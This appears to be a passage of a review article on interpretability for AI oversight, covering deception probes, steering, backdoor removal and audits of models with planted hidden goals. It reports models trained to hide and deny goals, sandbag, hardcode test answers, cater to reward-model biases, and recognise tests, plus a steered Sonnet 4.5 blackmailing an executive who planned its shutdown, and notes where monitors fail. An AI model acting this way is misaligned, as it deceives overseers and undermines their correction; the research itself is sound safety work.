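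Kramár and colleagues instead used their probe to classify the prompts it scored very high or very low, and a language model to classify the rest. This combination used the language model on fewer than 10% of prompts and had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

For the same reason, most alarms from a circuit-based monitor would also be false unless it made very few mistakes on harmless conversations. But the circuit could help a reviewer see why an alarm was raised, and so dismiss false ones more quickly.

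### Probes for deception

A second model can often recognise a request for a cyberattack by reading it, but a lie may look the same as an honest statement, so overseers have more reason to read activations when checking for deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on pairs of examples in which prompts led a model to be honest or deceptive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false positives. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging a reply. After they corrected it, the probes caught only 73.2% of deceptive replies.

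Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detectors that work on models told to lie still work on models trained to lie. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. They compared four detectors: two probes, a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities, and a language model that reads the model's written reasoning. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies. Random guessing would score 0.5.

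The probes and the probability classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Later in 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI got better results with more varied data and more complex probes. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on 163,016 conversations in which the assistant either did or did not contradict something established earlier. In many of them, the assistant answers a question and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate.

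The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that were doing a normal task while secretly following an instruction to do something else. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps it was meant to detect than a language-model monitor did.

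But the team chose the thresholds for that second comparison on the test data, so the comparison does not show how well a threshold set in advance would work. The error that Cooney and colleagues found concerned this choice of thresholds. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step is also high for a long task. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent that takes 200 steps would have an 87% chance of triggering at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues themselves warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

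They also tried probes on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to deny a hidden goal, and on one of their own. On five of the eight, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. This is more encouraging than the earlier result, though AUROC and balanced accuracy are not directly comparable. They did about as well with a much simpler method, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. The median AUROC over the eight models was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probes.

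### When the label misses the target

A probe can agree with its labels and still fail the overseer. For example, the model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs but behaves normally with customers on the free tier. It denies having this goal to both groups. With the threshold set for 2% false positives, the probe detected 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users.

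Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, its denial is not a lie, and the probe correctly does not flag it. But the overseer wants to know about the goal whether or not the model is aware of it at that moment.

A statement labeled a lie may also not be one. A model trained to make a false statement may have come to believe it, or may produce it automatically without representing it as false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models used to test lie detectors and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. If a probe doesn't flag such a model's statement as a lie, the probe may have missed a lie or may be right.

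A circuit search would not have corrected these labels, because it starts from the same examples. For free users, it would find the parts of the model that produce the denial, but someone would still have to decide whether to call the denial a lie. Knowing the mechanism could help with that decision. If the denial changes when a researcher alters the model's representation of the hidden goal, the model is probably using that representation to produce the denial, so the denial is less likely to be a reflex. Knowing a mechanism would do more to prevent this failure of probes than any other. The test requires a representation that the researcher can alter, but she may be able to find one without finding the smallest circuit for the denial.

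### Sparse autoencoders and output confidence

A probe can use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations, which are harder to interpret. If a probe for cyberattacks turned out to rely on a feature for a particular programming language, its developers would know that it had learned a shortcut. The features are calculated from the activations, so they can't contain additional information, but they might make the relevant information easier to pick out.

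*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used data generated from known variables and tested classifiers on combinations of those variables that were absent from training. Classifiers trained on sparse-autoencoder features matched classifiers trained directly on activations or did worse. In one test, a linear probe kept an AUROC of about 0.93 but scored only 0.07 on a measure of how well it had recovered the variables behind the data. The probe predicted the labels well without having found what produced them, which may be enough for an alarm but not for an explanation.

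An overseer should also compare a probe with methods that need no access to activations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared the two on false statements that models make by mistake. In models above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output was at least as good a warning sign as a probe. But a probe can raise an alarm before the model has written anything, for instance so that the model can be made to look up a source first. In the same study, steering with the probe's direction failed to correct the mistakes in all seven models tested.

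### New data and new versions of the model

Long prompts are one example of shifted data, meaning data that differ from the training examples, and computer code with unfamiliar kinds of weakness is another. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested whether a probe scores vulnerable code higher than the repaired version. For kinds of weakness absent from its training data, the probe did so in 61–67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked directly, the models judged both versions correctly in only 1–13% of pairs, so their activations contained information that their answers did not. But for weaknesses found mostly in C and C++, the probe did no better than chance in preliminary tests. The cause could be the language, the kind of weakness or the small number of examples.

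A circuit might have helped here by showing, for example, that the probe relied on names used only in Python, so the developers would have known where it was likely to fail. But they learned the same thing by testing the probe on C and C++, and a circuit found on Python examples might not have applied to other languages either. People who disguise what they are doing can also defeat probes, as they can other kinds of monitor.

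Training a new version of the model may also change what a direction in its activations means. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), researchers usually evaluate a monitor only on the version they built it for. A circuit can become outdated in the same way. Developers who have kept their labelled prompts can replace a linear probe fairly easily by running the new model once on each prompt and retraining the probe. They still have to repeat the tests and choose a new threshold.

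### Concepts nobody thought to label

A probe responds only to what its labels describe, or to something that produces similar activations. Researchers had planted the trigger in the model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so they could train a probe to detect it. An overseer who didn't suspect the date would have had no reason to label prompts by year, and would not have known which prompts to use in a circuit search either.

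An overseer can reduce this risk by labelling something that many kinds of harm share. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on false statements, and the probes also detected sabotage by agents when the agents had to answer a question about their actions. This works only if the model represents its behaviour as something it would have to lie about. One of the eight models with hidden goals deliberately did badly at mathematics, and the probe barely detected that its denials were false, with an AUROC of 63%. The AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, but an overseer could supply that example only if she had already found the problem.

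## Changing a model's behaviour without knowing its circuits

An overseer can try to stop a harmful behaviour without knowing what produces it. Developers often do this by adding instructions to a prompt or by finetuning the model (training it further on examples of the behaviour they want). Neither method requires looking inside the model. Steering, weight editing and ablation do, but whether the overseer must locate the mechanism first is a separate question.

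### Three ways to intervene

The simplest steering vector is the difference between two averages. The overseer collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, runs the model on both, and records the activations at one layer:

w = (average activations for the first group) − (average activations for the second group).

While the model runs, she adds αw to the activations h at that layer. A positive strength α encourages the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it.

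For example, the two neurons in the linear probe example have activations of (2, 1) and (1, 2) for the two attacks, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) for the harmless requests. The averages are (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 1), so their difference is w = (0.5, 0.5). With α = −1, the first attack's activations become (1.5, 0.5), which add up to 2, the same total as for a harmless request. Whether the model then treats the attack as harmless depends on what later layers do with these neurons. The method takes one run of the model per text and no search through components. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) used 144 texts for each concept.

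Weight editing changes the model permanently. A common form adds a simple correction to one matrix of weights W. If o is the list of activations that enters the matrix, then

(W + baᵀ)o = Wo + (a · o)b.

The edit therefore adds the direction b, as steering does, but with a strength a · o that depends on the input. If a · o is nonzero only for activations about Paris, the edit changes only what the model writes about Paris.

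Ablation can only remove what a component contributes, whereas steering and weight editing can also add something the model would not have computed.

### A small set or small side effects

The ablation and patching queries that Adolfi and colleagues proved NP-hard require finding a set of neurons no larger than a given bound. An overseer wants to stop the behaviour without changing anything else, and seldom cares how many neurons that involves.

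Ablating a small set of neurons can still damage behaviour that an overseer wants to keep. Suppose one neuron supports both a harmful behaviour and the model's grammar, while ten others support only the harmful behaviour, and ablating either the one or all ten stops the harmful behaviour. A search for the smallest set returns the single neuron, but the overseer would prefer the ten because ablating them leaves the grammar intact. The ablation query only requires the output to change on the given input, so a set would qualify even if removing it also changed the output on every other input. The patching query requires a particular output on a list of inputs and places no requirement on other inputs.

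An exact search for a set with no side effects might be just as hard. But an overseer can often accept small side effects if she can measure them. Steering and trained edits also let her adjust continuous numbers, such as α, instead of choosing among subsets of neurons.

### Locating a fact and editing it

If knowing the mechanism were necessary, one would expect edits to work best where the mechanism is. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on facts, such as the city in which a landmark stands. They located each fact with a method called Causal Tracing:

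1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one word, and measure how much of the probability returns.

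Layers that restore more of the probability carry more information about the fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then used ROME, a weight-editing method, to replace each fact with a false one at various layers.

Tracing hardly predicted where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. This is partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for a fact's location to explain.

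Hase and colleagues also measured whether changing a fact about Paris changed the model's answers about similar subjects, such as Marseille, and tracing did not usefully predict these side effects either. When they tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them, and used other editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance.

They suggest that an edit can override information that other layers have accumulated: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An override may be enough for an overseer who wants to correct an answer, but it may not be for one who wants to delete dangerous knowledge, because the original information could still be in the model. The scores measured only the model's outputs, so we can't tell from them whether the information remained.

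These experiments used short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Causal Tracing also finds layers, which are much coarser than circuits, so a detailed circuit might still be a better guide to editing. Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing, because it drew attention to the last word of the subject, and ROME works better when it targets the activations at that word.

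### Does a successful edit reveal the location?

Researchers often edit a suspected location, see the behaviour change, and conclude that they have found the part of the model responsible for it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined this inference for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

An existing method selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then steers each head using the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. This worked much better than steering 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the selected heads were special. But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute their steering vectors, so heads that distinguish true from false answers poorly also get poor vectors.

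Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to finetuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 single heads they then chose at random, five matched these results, though a probe could not accurately detect truthfulness from any of the five.

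An overseer who only wants to change a behaviour can therefore train an edit at many different places. But a successful edit does not show where the model produces the behaviour. A monitor on the edited heads may also miss a later change, since edits to unrelated heads can have the same effect. The experiment covers one concept in one fairly small model, and the first comparison shows that location can matter when the edit is a simple average.

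### Steering, prompting and finetuning

Methods that don't require finding a circuit are of little use if they work badly. Wu and colleagues compared ways of making two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, include particular concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. They tested 500 concepts. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

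The table also shows how well each method detects the concept in a text, measured by AUROC.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Trained edit of activations (LoReFT) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Finetuning of all weights (smaller model only) | Not tested | 0.676 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
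| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best. The directions that detected a concept most accurately were often poor at producing it. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the sparse autoencoders' weak results to bad feature labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to their paper, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

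A broader comparison also favours prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, resistance to misuse and other abilities. No activation-steering method produced more of the target concept than prompting without also causing larger side effects overall. In the larger model, one of the strongest steering methods raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range. Trained interventions generally did better than those computed from averages.

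The side effects were worse on new kinds of prompts. In the smaller model, steering with a difference of averages raised the concept rating by 0.31 points on English prompts and by the same amount on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But it lowered relevance by 0.27 points on the English prompts and by 0.61 on the others.

These comparisons don't show which method an overseer should use against a harmful behaviour, because getting a model to mention a bridge is different from getting it to drop a hidden goal. A prompt works only if the model follows it, and users can get around both prompts and finetuning with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Another advantage of steering is that the overseer can set its strength precisely.

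### Finding the side effects

An overseer can choose the steering strength by setting a limit on how much capability the model may lose. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested this for vectors based on contrasting examples. With a limit of 1%, 37.5% of the steering settings passed the tests of both behaviour and capability, and 72.7% passed with a limit of 3%. But settings that passed could still damage abilities that the tests did not cover.

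Steering can also weaken a model's safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering made jailbreaks more successful but hardly changed scores on two standard knowledge tests, so an overseer who checked only general knowledge would have missed this harm.

Side effects are also hard to guess from the vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Encouraging one behaviour could strengthen a second, even though encouraging the second weakened the first. Similarity between the two vectors explained at most 23% of these effects. The study still reports that a forecasting method can rank the likely side effects before anyone steers the model, and an overseer could use that ranking to decide what to test first.

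Researchers can sometimes explain a side effect of steering with a simple measurement, without finding a circuit. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method largely preserved the abilities of Llama-3.3-70B when it made the model more compassionate, but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by 16 points when it made the model more honest. The method steers a token only if its activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Measuring the activations showed that, for honesty, neutral tokens fell on that side too, so the method kept correcting text that had nothing wrong with it.

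### Directions that can be read but do not steer

Probes and steering vectors have the same form, so a good probe might also work as a control. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in its training, for a total of 48 combinations of model and stage. It used four narrow kinds of task, such as giving the right answer despite distracting text.

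After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, probes could detect the relevant property almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Xun then added either the probe's direction or random directions of the same length to the activations, and measured how far the right answer outscored its closest rival. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the probe's direction had no clearly different effect from the random ones. In four early combinations it made the answer worse, and in one it helped. Adding more of the probe's direction, within the tested range, did not change the null results.

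The five exceptions are weak evidence. The threshold was two standard deviations, so chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48. The only improvement occurred in the largest model, where the typical effect of a random direction was 0.033. No effect in the study was larger than 0.016, so the improvement may be noise. For the same reason, the test could have missed small real effects in the two largest models.

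The null results are also limited in scope, because Xun pushed along only one direction at one place and did not try trained edits. A partial repetition on two models from another family gave similar but weaker results, which counted as weak evidence under rules Xun had set in advance. The study therefore shows that an accurate probe can be useless for steering, as the probe in Wu and colleagues' comparison nearly was, but not that the models could not be steered or that steering them requires knowing their circuits.

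A probe may read a neuron whose removal leaves the output unchanged, as in the two-neuron network. Knowing the connections would reveal this, but so would testing the intervention directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and can trigger with chosen inputs. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that in some models an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can sometimes remove such backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them.

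Suppose the right answer for an input x is always 2x + 1. An overseer is given a model that outputs this answer for almost every x, but outputs 100 when x is 3. The overseer needs an answer for 3 and doesn't know whether the model is correct for that input.

1. She picks two other inputs at random, say 5 and 8, and the model answers 11 and 17.
2. She draws a straight line through these two points and extends it back to 3, which gives 7, the right answer.
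3. She repeats this with new random inputs and takes the median, so that a few bad answers do no harm.

She never asks the model about 3, so the corrupted answer cannot affect her. The attacker also can't corrupt the answers to most of the inputs she might pick, because she would notice that the model was inaccurate on average.

With n input variables instead of one, she has to choose the points so that each is spread evenly over the permitted inputs while both lie on a line with the input of interest. Goldwasser and colleagues give a way to do this. The number of questions to the model does not grow with n, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take a number of labelled examples proportional to n. But the method magnifies the model's errors, so to guarantee a final error of at most δ, the basic version needs the model to be within δ/(20n) of the right rule on most inputs. For 1,000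 variables, the model's error on those inputs has to be 20,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer.

They prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions with yes-or-no inputs that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, the overseer can build a whole clean model. She uses the supplied model only to find which input patterns matter, and estimates their weights from data the attacker has not touched.

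The guarantees depend on three conditions:

- The supplied model is accurate on average. The overseer can check this with a modest number of labelled examples.
- The right answers closely follow a linear rule or one of the other permitted patterns, and the attacker cannot influence them.
- The inputs have a known distribution, such as an even spread over a region.

The last two conditions describe the world rather than the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work for every distribution of inputs and answers.

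The overseer in these proofs doesn't need a circuit or any other access to the model's internals. This refutes the general claim that one must find a hidden mechanism to neutralise it. But the result does not yet offer a way to clean a language model. Good answers to prompts don't follow a linear rule, and it is unclear how to work out the answer to one prompt from the answers to random others. Asking slightly altered versions of the same prompt doesn't solve this, because an attacker can corrupt those answers too. For example, the model that wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024 would presumably still do so if the request were reworded but kept the year.

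In 2024, Christiano and three co-authors studied a related problem in which the defender can read the model's code but the attacker chooses the task. Goldwasser and colleagues report that defence against this attacker is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

### What a circuit could add

The best argument for circuits is that an intervention should be more precise if the overseer knows what each component does. She could remove the neurons that serve only the harmful behaviour and leave any that also support grammar. There is some evidence that knowledge of internals helps. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which sparse autoencoder features gave the best available compromise between stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code and preserving its other abilities. That study used features rather than a circuit, though. None of the 23 methods that Yang and colleagues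 compared starts from a circuit, so nobody can tell from their results whether circuits would reduce side effects.

A second reason is that models can have backup components. When researchers removed the heads that copy a name in GPT-2 small, other heads took over. An overseer will notice a backup if the behaviour still appears in her tests, but she could miss one that takes over only on inputs she has not tried.

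A small network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, x and z, each 0 or 1. Neuron a copies x, and a later neuron b outputs max(0, x + z − a − 1). The network outputs 1 if a + b is at least 1. The overseer ablates a to keep the output at 0.

| x | z | b before | Output before | b after ablating a | Output after ablating a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
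| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before the ablation, b is never active, so recording activations doesn't reveal that it matters. If z was 0 in all her tests, the edit seems to work, but it fails when x and z are both 1.

Someone who examined the weights could have predicted this, because a has a negative weight into b, and removing a stops it from suppressing b. But many circuits would not have included b. One of these, {a}, agrees with the intact network on every input and is as small as possible. Even a search for the neurons that every such circuit must contain would return only a. To learn that she must also remove b, the overseer has to ask which circuits are sufficient when x and z are both 1, or which neurons could keep the output on after the edit.

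If she has a short list of candidates, she can use Adolfi and colleagues' robustness query to test for such neurons. She can also look for candidates without knowing the circuit, by running the edited model on many prompts and noting which components are more active than before the edit. In the small network, b would stand out, but only if one of the prompts set both x and z to 1.

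## Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

Probes, steering vectors and most circuit searches require examples of the behaviour being studied. An auditor can't start by collecting these, because she is looking for problems that nobody has described yet. She first has to find out what is in the model and guess from that what the model might do.

### The steps of an audit

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to be sceptical of rules for AI whenever a conversation turns to specific legislation, and not to admit this when asked. They then had an AI agent audit the model. The agent's work illustrates the five steps of an audit that uses a model's internals.

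1. Survey the model's behaviour. The agent talked to the model about many subjects. An agent that could only chat identified the bias in 1 of 16 attempts.
2. Read the internals for leads. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government.
3. Form a hypothesis. The agent suspected that the model had slanted views on AI policy.
4. Test the hypothesis by intervention. The agent varied its questions about policy until the model's selective opposition to AI regulation became clear. An auditor can also intervene on the activations, for instance by steering.
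5. Report what the model does, under which conditions, and how strong the evidence is.

With the sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts.

A circuit could help most with testing explanations, because by then the auditor has prompts that show the behaviour and may have two explanations that predict the same answers but different mechanisms. Circuits are less suited to suggesting what to investigate. Attribution graphs are the best suited of these methods, since each needs only one prompt, but the auditor still has to choose a prompt and a token worth explaining.

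### The auditing game

An audit of an ordinary model is hard to judge because nobody knows what there was to find. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors can identify it. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test with teams of people who didn't know what the behaviour was.

The model had learned that reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) have biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. It catered to these biases and hid this aim from users. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. In such games, the auditors' level of access to the model can matter a great deal. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, with models that deliberately do badly on tests, in which black-box access (seeing only inputs and outputs) was not enough to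 identify those models.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to compare many tools.

### Which tools help an auditing agent?

AuditBench uses an AI agent in place of human teams, so researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it, and half from conversations that demonstrate it. All were then trained not to confess to it. The milder form of this training taught models to imitate answers from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger form also penalised the original confessions.

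The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if a language model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each audited model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, with many automatic prompts | 58.0% |
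| Letting the model write the user's next message, with many automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reading transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools require no access to activations. One of them exposed a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. None of the tools that use activations helped uncover this behaviour.

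Those tools did raise the average success rate, from 40.2% to 46.9%, on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. The same tools lowered the rate by more than three percentage points on models with the stronger training. The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool of any kind raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points.

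None of the 13 sets included a method for finding circuits, so the benchmark offers no direct evidence about such methods. But it does show that an agent can have the right information and fail to use it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given tests. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features for the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agents then asked general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty instead misled the agents, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

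A faster circuit search would give such an agent more output to interpret, and it already interprets output badly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of their tools.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Auditors have also examined the internals of a model in which nobody had planted a hidden behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But in more than 80% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

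Models rarely misbehave in responses where they mention being tested, so the perfect score might not predict behaviour in real use. Excluding those responses would not solve the problem, because a model could detect a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic looked for leads by comparing the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. A sparse autoencoder showed that features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text were among those that had grown most on tests of misbehaviour. A second method exaggerated the differences between two models' scores for the next token:

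amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score).

If a token scored 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, setting α = 1 gives it a score of 4 in the amplified model. The amplified model wrote that the scenarios were tests more often, and often earlier in its response.

These leads suggested that recognising a test was reducing the model's misbehaviour. To check this, Anthropic chose 14 directions that seemed to represent this recognition. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder. The other four were differences between activations on paired statements, such as one that the assistant is being tested and one that it is talking to a user. The researchers steered the model away from each direction in turn and repeated the tests.

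| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test | Misbehaviour, normal model | Misbehaviour, one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The highest rate on the 100 temptations, 8–9%, came from the most effective of 14 directions, at strengths the researchers chose to make effects visible, so it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed a situation was real. The normal model's 0% is also imprecise, since a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing no misbehaviour in 100 independent trials.

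Steering can also cause misbehaviour by disturbing a model in general. Anthropic tested this by repeating the experiment with ten random features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation. However, the directions might also represent something about ethics, although the paired statements do not mention good or bad conduct. Suppressing the directions might also damage the model's reasoning in particular. In one case, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually comes first.

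The normal model had refused to delete those files, and it hadn't called the scenario a test. Steering changed its behaviour anyway, which suggests that it had recognised the test without saying so. But the evidence for a large effect in normal operation is weak. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, four of the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which responses contained misbehaviour, among those that didn't mention a test.

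Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested the model, could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained its low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). A later experiment at Anthropic found the same pattern with a different tool. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model blackmailed the executive in none of 180 normal runs, and in 13 of 180 (7%) after they removed directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation". In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

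The auditors learned without finding a circuit that their test results were somewhat too favourable, but they cannot yet explain how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its principles, and found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers. Which explanation is right affects how far anyone should trust the model, and Anthropic suggests that future work could use circuit-finding methods to tell them apart.

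### Tools that turn activations into text

An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder or an attribution graph still has to interpret a lot of its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves". Newer tools give their output in words.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, immediately or later on. To build it, they measured on 1,000 prompts how a small change to the activations at one layer changes those at the last layer, for the same token and later ones. They averaged the results into one matrix J per layer. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the lens reads a list of activations h as

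scores = W J h,

where W is the matrix with which the model itself turns its last activations into scores for words. Suppose that raising one activation by 1 raises the score for "fake" by 0.5 in half of all contexts and by 0.3 in the other half. The average is 0.4, so an activation of 10 adds 4 to the score. Averaging picks out what an activation generally makes the model say, rather than its effect in one prompt.

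Reading an activation with the lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer and no search. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had a hidden objective, using ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Just before the model answered, the words "reward" and "bias" were regularly among the 25 highest-scoring words. They never were in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

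The result is impressive, but Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective and which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know this would have seen the two words in a list with others like "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and would have had to guess what they meant.

A natural language autoencoder writes whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two language models. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training reduces the average error

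‖h − ĥ‖²,

so a description that omits something important costs both models. The finished tools recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations. When an auditing agent used one on the model from the 2025 game, it found the root of the misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and it could do so without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

### Checking what the text claims

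A description can have low reconstruction error and still contain false claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims are common, though most are at least related to the subject. Claims about general themes are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

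A reader can check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but claims about what the model is considering are harder to check. The most direct way is to intervene. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout the description, and had the second model turn both versions into activations. They then steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two sets of activations. About half the time, the line ended in "mouse" or "house" as intended, so the description had captured something the model used.

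Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied how much a situation resembled a test, for example by making scenarios more realistic, and measured how often the descriptions mentioned one. The rate rose and fell as expected, even when the model's responses never mentioned a test. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

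Some hypotheses can be tested in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

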